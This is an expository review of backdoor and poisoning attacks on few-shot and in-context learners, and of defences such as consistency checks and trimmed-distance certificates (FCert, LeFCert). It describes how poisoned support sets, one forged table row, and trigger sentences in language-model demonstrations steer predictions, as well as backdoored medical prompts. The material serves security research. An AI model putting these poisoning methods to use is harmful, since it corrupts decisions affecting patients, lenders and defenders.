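Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tested six established backdoor methods on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. The attacker could tamper with the support set but not the pretrained feature extractor. Four of the methods (BadNet, Blended, Refool and WaNet) add a mark to pictures from other classes and relabel them as the attacker's target class. The other two, Label-Consistent and TUAP, mark pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

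The table's "attack" columns give the percentage of marked queries that the adapted model assigned to the attacker's class, and the "clean" columns give clean accuracy. Baseline++ is a conventionally pretrained network with a new last layer fitted to the support set. FLBA is Liu and colleagues' own attack.

| | Attack: Baseline++ | Attack: MAML | Attack: prototypical networks | Clean: Baseline++ | Clean: MAML | Clean: prototypical networks |
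|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.2 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| BadNet | 36.2 | 50.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| Blended | 52.3 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| Refool | 69.8 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| WaNet | 59.7 | 44.0 | 20.7 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 26.3 |
| Label-Consistent | 14.5 | 26.4 | Not applicable | 55.1 | 62.3 | Not applicable |
| TUAP | 34.8 | 77.1 | Not applicable | 64.9 | 58.6 | Not applicable |
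| FLBA | 89.1 | 81.2 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 |

With only five classes, even a model without a backdoor puts 17 to 19% of marked queries in the attacker's class, so a success rate near 20% means the attack had no effect.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the six standard methods fail for two reasons. The first is overfitting. A pretrained extractor gives a marked picture nearly the same feature vector as the unmarked original, and a handful of examples is too few for the model to learn the difference. If the attacker marks only a few pictures, the model learns the real classes and ignores the mark, but marking more of them makes the model learn the mark and get worse at the real classes.

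The second reason is that tampering is easier to see in a small set. Marking and relabelling one picture per class alters 20% of the support set, whereas attackers on large datasets usually alter less than 10%. In one of the paper's examples, pictures of wolves are labelled "bowl", which anyone who looked through the set would notice. Methods that keep the correct labels avoid this problem, but they put the same odd patch on several of the few pictures.

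Some of these attacks still succeeded often. Refool worked on 70% of marked queries with Baseline++ while lowering clean accuracy by only 6 points, and TUAP worked on 77% with MAML. With these two learners, protection depended largely on the user looking at the images and noticing the manipulation.

With prototypical networks, by contrast, none of the four applicable methods did better than chance. Liu and colleagues point out that these networks do no training on the support set. Their fixed extractor can't learn to respond to a mark that barely affects its output. Relabelling a marked snail as a bed therefore just pulls the bed prototype towards snails in general, which would explain why clean accuracy fell by about 20 points or more while the backdoor never formed.

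### A backdoor made for small support sets

The few-shot learning backdoor attack (FLBA) gets around both problems. The attacker looks for a mark that already has a strong effect on the pretrained extractor's output, rather than teaching the model a new one, so marked images land far from ordinary ones in feature space. The attacker then changes the pixels of the support images by at most 8/255, without adding the mark to them or making any label incorrect. This moves images of the chosen class slightly towards the mark's position in feature space and all other images away from it. As a result, the closest match for a marked query is the attacker's chosen class.

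The attack worked on all three learners, including prototypical networks, which assigned 60% of marked queries to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy fell by 6 points on Baseline++, 2 on MAML and 8 on prototypical networks. A user without spare labelled pictures could not measure a drop that size. The attack also reached 87% on R2-D2, and 77% on Baseline++ with one example per class.

Defences applied after the attack had little effect. Ten rounds of further training on the original, unaltered support set left the attack's success rate above 80%, and random changes to brightness, contrast or colour lowered it by about one point at most. Neural Cleanse, a standard tool that searches a finished classifier for signs of a backdoor, flags scores above 2, and FLBA scored 0.67.

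The attack is demanding, though, because in the main experiments the attacker altered all 25 images. The success rate on Baseline++ fell from 89% to 54% when the attacker altered only the five images of the chosen class, and to 74% when the attacker altered only the other twenty. An attacker who supplies just one class is therefore weaker but still dangerous.

The attacker also has to know which pretrained extractor the user will adapt. When Liu and colleagues prepared the images on one extractor and tested them on another, the attack's success rate fell to about 20%, which is chance level. Preparing them on several extractors at once raised the rate to just over 40%. Public extractors remove this obstacle, and with four versions of CLIP, FLBA succeeded on 82 to 99.9% of marked queries.

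Finally, the mark is visible on the query image. It was a patch of 16 by 16 pixels on an 84 by 84 image, or 3.6% of the area. With a 6 by 6 patch, the attack succeeded only 37% of the time. Someone watching the camera might notice such a patch, but many classifiers run without human monitoring.

Inspection by eye therefore catches wrong labels and visible marks but probably not this attack. The latter is uncertain because Liu and colleagues printed sample pictures but did not test whether people could pick out the altered ones.

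### Checking a class against itself

A program may detect changes that a person can't see. When an attacker alters a whole class, the five pictures can still be consistent with one another, and *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) uses this consistency to detect the attack.

In the first test, the learner had to classify one of the five pictures using the other four. A prototypical network was right 68% of the time with clean mini-ImageNet pictures and 99.9% of the time with altered ones. By this measure, the altered pictures fit together better than clean ones, so a check for pictures that don't match the rest would not catch them.

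The agreement depends on fine pixel patterns, however, and a filter that smooths the picture can destroy them. The check on each class has four steps:

1. Hold out one of the five pictures.
2. Classify it using the other four, and record the score for every class.
3. Filter the four pictures, classify the held-out picture again, and record the new scores.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

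In symbols, with S for the four pictures, q for the held-out one, r for the filter and h for the learner's scores, the total is

$$U = \big\|\,h(r(S),\,q) - h(S,\,q)\,\big\|_1$$

Filtering has little effect on clean pictures, so U stays small. It moves altered pictures back towards their correct positions, so the held-out picture no longer matches them.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. An ordinary autoencoder detected attacks poorly, so Tan and colleagues trained theirs to preserve the picture's feature vector as well as its pixels. Its training data did not include the test classes. The table gives detection scores on mini-ImageNet when the attacker altered all five pictures of a class. A score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered set has a higher U than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The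 first number is for projected gradient descent with a limit of 12/255, and the second is for an attack that keeps the overall size of the change small. Relation networks and cross-attention networks are metric-based learners that compare images with a trained module instead of a fixed distance.

| Filter | Relation network | Cross-attention network | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.973 |
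| Median of neighbouring pixels | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.995 / 0.963 | 0.998 / 0.945 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.999 / 0.960 |
| Added random noise | 0.765 / 0.455 | 0.657 / 0.007 | 0.998 / 0.902 |

Even a simple median filter did well. Random noise was unreliable, and its score of 0.007 means that clean sets nearly always looked more suspicious than altered ones. A defender can't fix this by reversing the rule, because whether the rule should be reversed depends on the attack.

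*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* suggests setting the threshold by measuring U on clean support sets and accepting, for example, 5% false alarms. At that setting, a detection score of 0.999 implies that the check catches at least 97% of altered classes. A score of 0.973 guarantees only 45%, though the real figure is probably higher. A five-class task requires five checks, so if false alarms were independent, about 23% of clean tasks would trigger at least one. Someone who can take five new photographs of a telephone could tolerate that rate, but it would be a nuisance for a service that adapts to thousands of customers' uploads a day.

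The check is weaker when the attacker alters only one of the five pictures. If that picture is the one held out, the filter isn't applied to it. Tan and colleagues suggest holding out each picture in turn and averaging the results. They also found that attacks with a single altered picture did less harm, so missing them matters less. The method can't run with one example per class, since holding out the only picture leaves nothing to compare it with.

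### An attacker who knows the filter

In all of these tests, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but built the attack as if no detector existed, so the scores above apply only to attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the filter. Such an attacker could use gradients through the autoencoder to look for changes that do harm and survive filtering. *ASSET* (2023), which detects backdoored data in larger training sets, includes a test of this kind. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector's design and data, and adds further noise to each poisoned example to evade detection.

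These experiments also did not test the check against FLBA. The filter might expose FLBA's pixel changes, which are within the range of sizes that Tan and colleagues tried, but those changes are meant to shift each class slightly rather than replace it. Filtering would do little against an attacker who selects harmful but genuine photographs, because they have no altered pixels to remove.

### Trimmed distances

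Wang, Zou and Jia regard such defences as part of a cycle in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Their alternative, FCert, is designed to work without identifying the bad examples. It classifies a query so that a limited number of altered support images can't change the answer, whatever they contain.

A plain average has no such limit. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) replaces it with a spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to a class's support vectors. The median is less sensitive to a mislabelled picture. FCert also uses robust statistics, but it works on the distances to one query, which are single numbers and much easier to bound.

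For each class, FCert measures the distance in feature space from the query to each of the K support images and sorts the results so that $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_K$. It drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, and averages the rest:

$$R = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i$$

The class with the smallest R wins. With five examples per class and K′ = 2, only the middle distance remains.

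Suppose a query lies at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the five bed pictures and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the five snail pictures. The middle distances are 3 and 8, so FCert predicts "bed". Now suppose an attacker can replace two pictures in each class with any others. To make "bed" look as bad as possible, the attacker replaces the two nearest bed pictures with very distant ones. To make "snail" look good, the attacker replaces the two farthest snail pictures with copies of the query.

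| | Bed | Snail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean distances | 1, 2, **3**, 4, 5 | 6, 7, **8**, 9, 10 |
| Worst case, two pictures replaced in each class | 3, 4, **5**, far, far | 0, 0, **6**, 7, 8 |

The middle distances become 5 and 6. Since 5 is still below 6, the prediction remains "bed" under every attack of this kind, including those not yet invented. If the attacker replaces three bed pictures, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker then chooses the middle distance.

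The general rule follows the same reasoning. Replacing the T nearest pictures with distant ones slides the window of retained distances T places up the sorted list, and replacing the T farthest with near ones slides it T places down. For T no larger than K′, the highest and lowest values the attacker can force are

$$R_{\max}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i, \qquad R_{\min}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i$$

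FCert certifies the prediction if $R_{\max}$ for the predicted class is below $R_{\min}$ for every other class. Wang and colleagues consider one attacker who can alter T pictures in every class, as in the example, and another who can alter T pictures in total and choose how to divide them among the classes.

Trimming less makes the guarantee weaker. In the example, setting K′ = 1 reduces the guarantee to one altered picture per class, even though the gap between the classes is the same. Wang and colleagues found that heavier trimming gave more protection and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean data, and they use the heaviest possible trimming by default. The calculation is also fast. With CLIP features, FCert took 0.36 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.34 for a prototypical network.

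The proof starts from a clean support set, but a user's set may already contain altered pictures. The argument also works in reverse. If at most two pictures in each class were altered, then replacing those pictures in the user's set would restore the clean one. A certificate computed on the user's set therefore guarantees that the clean set would have given the same answer, though that answer can still be wrong.

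### Where the guarantee stops

Trimming has to leave at least one distance, so K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down. Five examples per class allow two altered pictures, and three allow one. With one or two examples per class, there is no guarantee. Small support sets are therefore harder to protect here, because the tolerated share stays just under half while an attacker has to replace fewer pictures.

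Protection can end abruptly under an actual attack. Wang and colleagues tested FCert on 15 bird species with 15 pictures each, trimming the five smallest and five largest distances. The table gives FCert's accuracy.

| Altered pictures per class | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 53.6% | 0% |

Most of the attacks that Tan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied alter every picture of a class, so the guarantee does not cover them. FCert does not protect a user who downloads all the telephone pictures from one website if that website is hostile. Collecting the pictures from several unrelated sources makes it more plausible that fewer than half are bad, which the certificate assumes.

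FCert also assumes that the feature extractor is sound. If someone has planted a flaw in it, the distances are wrong before any trimming begins. For an altered query, the certificate still guarantees that the bad support pictures did not influence how the model classified it. But the alteration alone may cause an error, as Goldblum and colleagues showed with clean support sets. Wang and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

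Reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference were not sure that poisoning few-shot tasks is a common or realistic threat in most settings.

### Using the names of the classes

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* builds directly on FCert. Its system, LeFCert, uses CLIP, which can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a snail" into a vector in the same space as the pictures. The attacker can alter support images and their labels but not the names of the classes, so the names are a source of information that poisoning doesn't reach. LeFCert's score for a class is

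$$R = \sum_{\text{kept}} p_i \;+\; \lambda\,\bar q\; d\big(f(x),\,t\big)$$

Here the $p_i$ are the query's distances to the support images after trimming, t is the vector for the class name, and $\bar q$ is the trimmed average distance between the support images and t. The number λ sets how much the name counts, and with λ = 0 LeFCert reduces to FCert. The stated aim is for the name to count more when the support images match it well, but the weight in the final formula is a distance, so it grows when they match it badly.

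The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of queries that a method is guaranteed to classify correctly despite altered pictures, for 5-way 10-shot tasks on tiered-ImageNet. This dataset is similar to mini-ImageNet but larger. The columns show the total number of altered pictures. The two voting methods are older. One takes a vote among the nearest support images, and the other splits the support set into groups and takes a vote among classifiers built from each group, so that an altered picture can corrupt only one vote.

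| | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among groups | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert-LD, small changes only | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |

Each figure is based on 50 queries, so gaps of a few points mean little. LeFCert's lead over FCert at three altered pictures is large enough to take seriously, and it was similar on CIFAR-FS, at 96% against 72%. Both methods drop to zero at five altered pictures, because all five can be in the same class and make up half of its examples.

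The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to have CLIP classify pictures from the class names alone. With no support set to poison, its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. The LeFCert paper describes this approach as limited in accuracy but does not report its accuracy alongside LeFCert's. For everyday objects, part of LeFCert's advantage may come from relying less on the support set. Class names would help less with a new employee's face or a machine part that has only a serial number.

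LeFCert-LD continues to give guarantees beyond five pictures by assuming that the attacker changes each one only slightly. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, removes the noise with a generative model, and averages the resulting feature vectors. A theorem then limits how far the average can move. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the picture changes by a total (Euclidean) distance of at most r, the feature vector moves by at most

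$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\; r$$

With the settings used (σ = 1 and r = 0.1), this is 0.08. That is small for vectors of length 1, so even several altered pictures can't shift the distances much.

However, the limit r = 0.1 is very tight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255 gives a total distance of about 12, which is about 120 times the limit. The 48% in the last column therefore doesn't apply to attacks with the usual pixel limit. LeFCert-LD is also slow, taking about an hour for the 50 queries that LeFCert handled in under six seconds.

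A third version assumes, more realistically, that the attacker must use one poisoned support set for all queries. FCert checks each query separately, as though the attacker could prepare a new set of bad pictures for each one. With a shared set, the choice of classes that most harms one query may not affect another. In a larger test with 100 queries per class, assuming a shared set raised LeFCert's certified accuracy on tiered-ImageNet from 71% to 85% with four altered pictures.

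All of these certificates are for models that choose among a few classes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) develops guarantees against poisoned training data for language models that write text, including models that follow instructions or call software tools. It reviews earlier methods, including FCert, and finds that none directly covers text generation.

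## Learners that adapt from context without changing their weights

A large transformer can learn a task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. The user supplies labelled examples and an unlabelled query, and the network outputs the query's label in a single pass, with no gradient steps and no new last layer. The labelled examples form the context, which serves as the support set. SNAIL was a forerunner of this approach.

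Whether in-context learning counts as meta-learning depends on how the model acquired the ability. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) point out that meta-learning explicitly trains a model to adapt to new tasks, while language models acquire the ability through general pretraining on text. Their model, GEOM, is a transformer meta-trained on 5-way 5-shot image tasks. The best-known model of this kind, TabPFN, works on tabular data.

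### Training on invented tables

TabPFN (tabular prior-data fitted network) predicts one column of a table from the others. A hospital might give it the records of 500 past patients with known outcomes as context, and a new patient as the query. Its training follows the same pattern as the episodes used for few-shot image learners. As *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes it, a program invents a complete dataset, splits it into a context D and held-out rows, and updates the weights φ to reduce the loss on the held-out rows:

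$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{D,(x,y)}\big[-\log q_\phi(y \mid x, D)\big]$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y, given the row x and the context. The program generates the datasets from random models of cause and effect, and *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the number of datasets as about 130 million. The loss is lowest when $q_\phi$ equals the probability that a statistician would calculate if they knew how the program generates datasets and treated the context as evidence. TabPFN therefore learns a general method of weighing evidence, and the context supplies all the evidence about the specific task.

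Attackers can still tamper with the context after a model is released, and the context can see much more activity than a folder of 25 photographs. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, notes that some data platforms run these models directly on the table where an organisation keeps its records. Anyone who can write to that table can influence the next prediction.

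The premise about reused experience applies only partly to these learners. Outsiders have little chance to poison meta-training data that a program generated, although an attacker could still tamper with the published weights. A poisoned context does not change the weights, so the next prediction is clean once someone deletes the bad rows, whereas Chen and colleagues' backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean images. However, if a system saves its context and uses it for every query, the bad rows can affect every prediction until someone removes them.

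The premise that each example carries much weight looks doubtful here, because a context can hold thousands of rows.

### One false row among 2,400

Alparslan tested this with TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, a similar model with a different architecture, on 30 public two-class datasets, using contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one row, such as the attacker's own loan application. The attacker knows the row's values and can write to the table, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The attack replaces a random context row with an exact copy of the target row with the wrong label.

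One copy with the wrong label flipped 65% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's, and three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

A prototypical network would probably have resisted this attack. With 1,200 rows in a class, one extra row moves the class average less than a thousandth of the way towards that row. TabICL's decisions also roughly follow class averages, but its vector for the target row, unlike a prototypical network's, depends on the context. The false row rotates that vector towards the average of the wrong class.

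TabPFN classifies by a weighted vote over the context rows. The weights sum to 1, and the probability of the wrong label is the total weight of the rows with that label. A false row in the context receives weight itself and also increases the weight of genuine rows of the wrong class.

Alparslan calls this sound inference from forged evidence. If the table contains a record identical to the query, that record's outcome is a sensible prediction. Five false copies failed to change the prediction for some target rows, and most of those rows had an exact duplicate with the correct label elsewhere in the context.

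Some conventional models have the same weakness. When Alparslan trained a random forest on the poisoned rows, its predictions almost always flipped, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was about as vulnerable as TabPFN and TabICL. Logistic regression hardly changed, probably because it fits a few coefficients to all the rows at once. Although each false row targeted only one prediction, the same row worked on several very different models without a surrogate or search. Oldewage and colleagues' crafted images, by contrast, often failed on a second feature extractor.

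In-context learning mainly changes when manipulated data takes effect. A conventional model has to be retrained before a false row can affect it, while TabPFN reads the table when it makes a prediction. An attacker can insert the row, wait for the decision and then delete the row. Investigators can then find the cause only if the system recorded which context it used.

This form of the attack is easy to detect, because a system can search the context for duplicates of the query before each prediction. A search for exact matches would miss a slightly altered copy, though such a copy might also flip fewer predictions.

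### Planted rows and flipped labels

An attacker who doesn't know the queries in advance can plant a backdoor in the context. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tried this on models that classify network traffic as malicious or benign. The context held 2,000 records, half malicious and half benign. In ten of them, the attacker set certain features to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelled the records benign. The attacker later gave malicious traffic the same feature values. For comparison, the researchers also tried an attack that only relabelled malicious records as benign.

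| Change to the context | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% label corruption | Clean accuracy | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% label corruption | Clean accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Ten marked records (0.5%) | Marked malicious traffic classified as benign | 95.9% | 99.7% |

Ten planted records gave the attacker almost complete control over TabPFN's output on marked traffic, while a much larger number of wrong labels did little damage to its general performance. A simple check for extreme values would catch the mark, though. The experiment can't show whether in-context learners are easier to backdoor than conventional ones, because XGBoost, the conventional model in the comparison, was trained on clean records.

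Nassiri and colleagues also filled up to a fifth of the context with genuine, correctly labelled records that lay close to the opposite class. This caused no systematic loss of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' search did reduce accuracy, but it chose the whole support set and was guided by the model's own errors. Nassiri and colleagues used a simple distance rule and chose at least 1,600 records at random, so a stronger selection attack might still work.

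Other attempts to lower TabPFN's overall performance have also had limited effect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared it with XGBoost on 49 datasets. An attack on the most central rows of the context lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. By this measure, TabPFN's learning from context was no more fragile than XGBoost's ordinary training.

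### Controlling a regression with one example

In regression, where the output is a number, one example can control the prediction completely. Anwar and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer, trained to infer linear rules from examples. Such a network in effect takes one gradient step on its context. With M examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, its prediction has the form

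$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\; x_q^{\top}\Gamma x_i$$

where Γ is a matrix that the network learned in training. Suppose an attacker replaces one example with $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$, and let s be what the other examples contribute to the prediction. To force any chosen output $y_{\text{bad}}$, the attacker solves for the label:

$$\tilde y = \frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}} - s)}{x_q^{\top}\Gamma \tilde x}$$

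For a random $\tilde x$, the denominator is almost never zero, so a solution exists. If M is 40, s is 2, the denominator is 1 and the attacker wants the model to predict −10, the false label has to be −480. The required label grows with the number of examples, as does the displacement needed to move a class average, but the attack remains possible however long the context is.

A label of −480 would stand out among ordinary ones. The attacker can instead keep an ordinary label and alter the features, which may then look unusual. Both attacks require knowing the query. Ordinary least squares has a similar weakness because its predictions are also linear in the labels. The theorem therefore describes a flaw of simple regression methods that the transformer has learned to imitate.

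Standard transformers with eight layers were vulnerable too. Altering the features of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's value, while attacks on labels alone generally needed several examples. Adversarial training helped considerably. Models trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven, and adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly when its attacks altered features.

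Longer contexts protected the models when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed. Adding layers did not consistently help. However, *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that it takes more misleading examples to change the output of deeper models. Its examples are factually correct statements that happen to distract the model, and a model that resists them may not resist examples optimised to do harm.

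### Demonstrations in language models

In a language model, the labelled examples in a prompt are called demonstrations. A system may retrieve them from a dataset, so an attacker who can edit that dataset can alter the demonstrations. He, Xu and colleagues developed such an attack, ICLPoison, in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*. Words can't change by a tiny amount as pixels can, so the attack searches for small edits to the text that strongly alter the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the attack reduced accuracy by up to 10% in tests on models that included GPT-4 (2023).

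A backdoor can use demonstrations whose labels are all correct. In a film-review classification example from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to some of the negative reviews in the prompt, so that the model associates the sentence with the negative label. The attacker assembles the whole prompt and the user only submits queries, so this attack requires more access than editing a few entries in a dataset.

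The 10% drop and the 65% of predictions that one false row flipped in TabPFN aren't directly comparable, because ICLPoison is designed to lower accuracy over many queries, while Alparslan's attack needs to change only one chosen prediction. A language model also learned in pretraining what a negative review looks like, so it can probably discount some bad demonstrations. TabPFN receives columns of numbers and can infer what they mean only from the context.

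### Six wrong labels out of 25

Braccaioli and colleagues tested GEOM on contexts of 25 images in which 2, 6 or 12 had the wrong label. They used 30 image collections, including animals, plant diseases and satellite photographs. Average accuracy across all 30 was 70.9% with correct labels, 69.5% with two wrong and 64.8% with six wrong. On one collection of animal photographs, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.4% with six wrong labels and to 72.6% with twelve.

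GEOM was therefore fairly tolerant of errors in about a quarter of its labels. Wrong labels during meta-training did even less harm. Average accuracy was 70.7% when a quarter of the context labels were wrong during meta-training and all were correct at test time.

Tolerance of random label errors is little evidence of robustness to an attacker, because random errors are spread across classes. Suppose six errors fall at random in a task with five classes of five images each. On average, 3.8 of the five bed pictures keep the label "bed", and the other 1.2 are scattered over the four other classes. When a learner compares a new bed photograph with similar images in the context, "bed" is still the most common label among them by a wide margin.

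An attacker could relabel three of the bed pictures as "snail", so that most of the beds in the context carry that label. A learner that follows the majority would then misclassify new beds. This attack changes 12% of the labels, half the share that GEOM tolerated. Six random errors would give most of a class's pictures the same wrong label in only about one context in 40. Average accuracy would also hide much of the damage, because a model that fails on every bed but classifies the other four classes as before loses at most 20 points.

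The same reasoning applies to tables. Even if a fifth of all labels are wrong, most rows similar to a given query are still labeled correctly. But Alparslan's attacker puts a single false label among the rows the model will use as evidence for the target row.

### Rewriting the context as a defence

The defender can also change the context. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) began by measuring evasion in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The attack had to obey each dataset's rules, so a salary, for example, couldn't become negative. The table gives the percentage of positive cases that each model classified correctly before and after the attack. STG is a conventionally trained neural network for tabular data.

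| | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | XGBoost | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 59.7 → 9.0 | 59.6 → 10.2 | 67.9 → 10.3 | 66.0 → 52.6 |
| Phishing addresses | 97.1 → 25.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 93.3 → 56.9 |
| Intensive-care survival | 70.7 → 30.8 | 75.5 → 30.5 | 80.4 → 35.7 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The two in-context learners were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. Their true robustness on phishing addresses is probably lower than measured, because a longer search found stronger attacks.

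The defence applies adversarial training to the context without changing the weights. It sets aside part of the context, alters those rows to fool the model, and puts them back with their correct labels. It then repeats this with other parts, so the context gradually fills with correctly labelled attacks. On the loan data, the defence raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% and did better than adversarial fine-tuning of the weights, but an adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%.

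Goldblum and colleagues gained far less from adversarial training during MAML's adaptation, perhaps partly because MAML had only 25 images, while these contexts held up to 10,000 rows. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* uses a related method against people who adjust their own records to get a better decision. It adds constructed examples of such adjustments to the context.

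Neither defence is designed to stop someone who can write to the context. Hardening a context is also worth the effort only if it is stored and reused, so a false row in it can do damage for longer.

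## Using few-shot learners where errors are costly

An attacker needs access to the support set, the context or the shared model, so the danger depends on how an organisation sets up its few-shot learner as well as on the method. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that can learn to recognise a rare condition from a few labelled scans. Before relying on it, the hospital has to find out:

- who can supply or change the support examples
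- who trained the shared model
- how badly the adapted model fails on the worst support set that those people could plausibly produce
- whether its errors fall mainly on one class

Records and contracts can answer the first two. The other two require tests, and published experiments answer them only in part.

### Who supplies the examples

If the hospital's own radiologists choose and label every scan, only an insider or an intruder can poison the support set. If some scans come from other hospitals or a public collection, the hospital can calculate each source's share of each class. A source that supplies three of a class's five examples can control that class even if the hospital uses FCert's trimmed distances. Wang and colleagues proved that the limit FCert calculates for each query is exact, meaning that some attack can change the answer or force a tie by altering one more example than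 the limit allows.

When a system reads its context from a database, anyone who can write to the database can supply some of that context. Alparslan's attack on tabular models usually needed only one false row.

The hospital can use experiments to estimate how much damage an attack would do, but not how likely one is. Estimating the likelihood would require a record of real attacks on few-shot learners, and researchers staged all the attacks in the studies above. The real incidents in NIST's taxonomy, such as the corruption of the chatbot Tay, involved other kinds of learner.

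### Who trained the shared model

Even with a clean support set, the adapted model can contain a backdoor if someone else did the adapting. *BAPLE++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four medical models that resemble CLIP. These models classify an image by comparing its vector with the vector of a phrase for each class, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the class name. In prompt learning, a developer replaces the hand-written part of the phrase with a short series of learned vectors, called a prompt, and leaves the image and text encoders frozen. Khan and colleagues learned each prompt from 32 labelled images per class. The models are not strictly meta-learners, because they were not trained on few-shot episodes, but they adapt similarly to a few-shot learner with a frozen feature extractor.

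The attacker learns the prompt p and a pattern of faint noise δ together:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_p} L\big(f(B(x);p),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean images $D_c$. The second trains it to assign marked images B(x) to the attacker's class. The mark is the noise, limited to 8/255 per pixel, plus a 24-by-24-pixel patch in the bottom left corner.

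Khan and colleagues describe two ways such a prompt could reach a hospital. A dishonest service provider could tune it on clean images the hospital supplied, or an attacker could publish it in a public repository. In both cases, the hospital would not find the attack by checking its own support images.

The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC contain chest X-rays, while Kather and DigestPath contain images of tissue. The last two columns give the share of marked images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, before and after a repair.

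| | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 5.1 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 19.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3 | 84.1 | 100 | 54.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2 | 63.6 | 99.9 | 30.8 |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8 | 87.8 | 98.2 | 21.2 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9 | 89.3 | 95.5 | 66.6 |
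| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6 | 90.3 | 82.0 | 66.4 |

The attack succeeded on at least 82% of marked images in all twelve combinations. Clean accuracy fell by more than 3 points in only one of them, MedCLIP on MIMIC. Small differences in clean accuracy are unreliable because the figures for clean prompts come from an earlier paper. The attacker also has to mark a patient's scan, which requires access to the images between the scanner and the classifier.

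A backdoored prompt can also work on a model other than the one it was made for. Moving a prompt and its noise from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 points, but moving them in the other direction weakened the attack considerably. How well the attack transferred between the two tissue models depended on the dataset. On DigestPath, the backdoor remained nearly as effective, but clean accuracy dropped substantially, which would give a user some warning.

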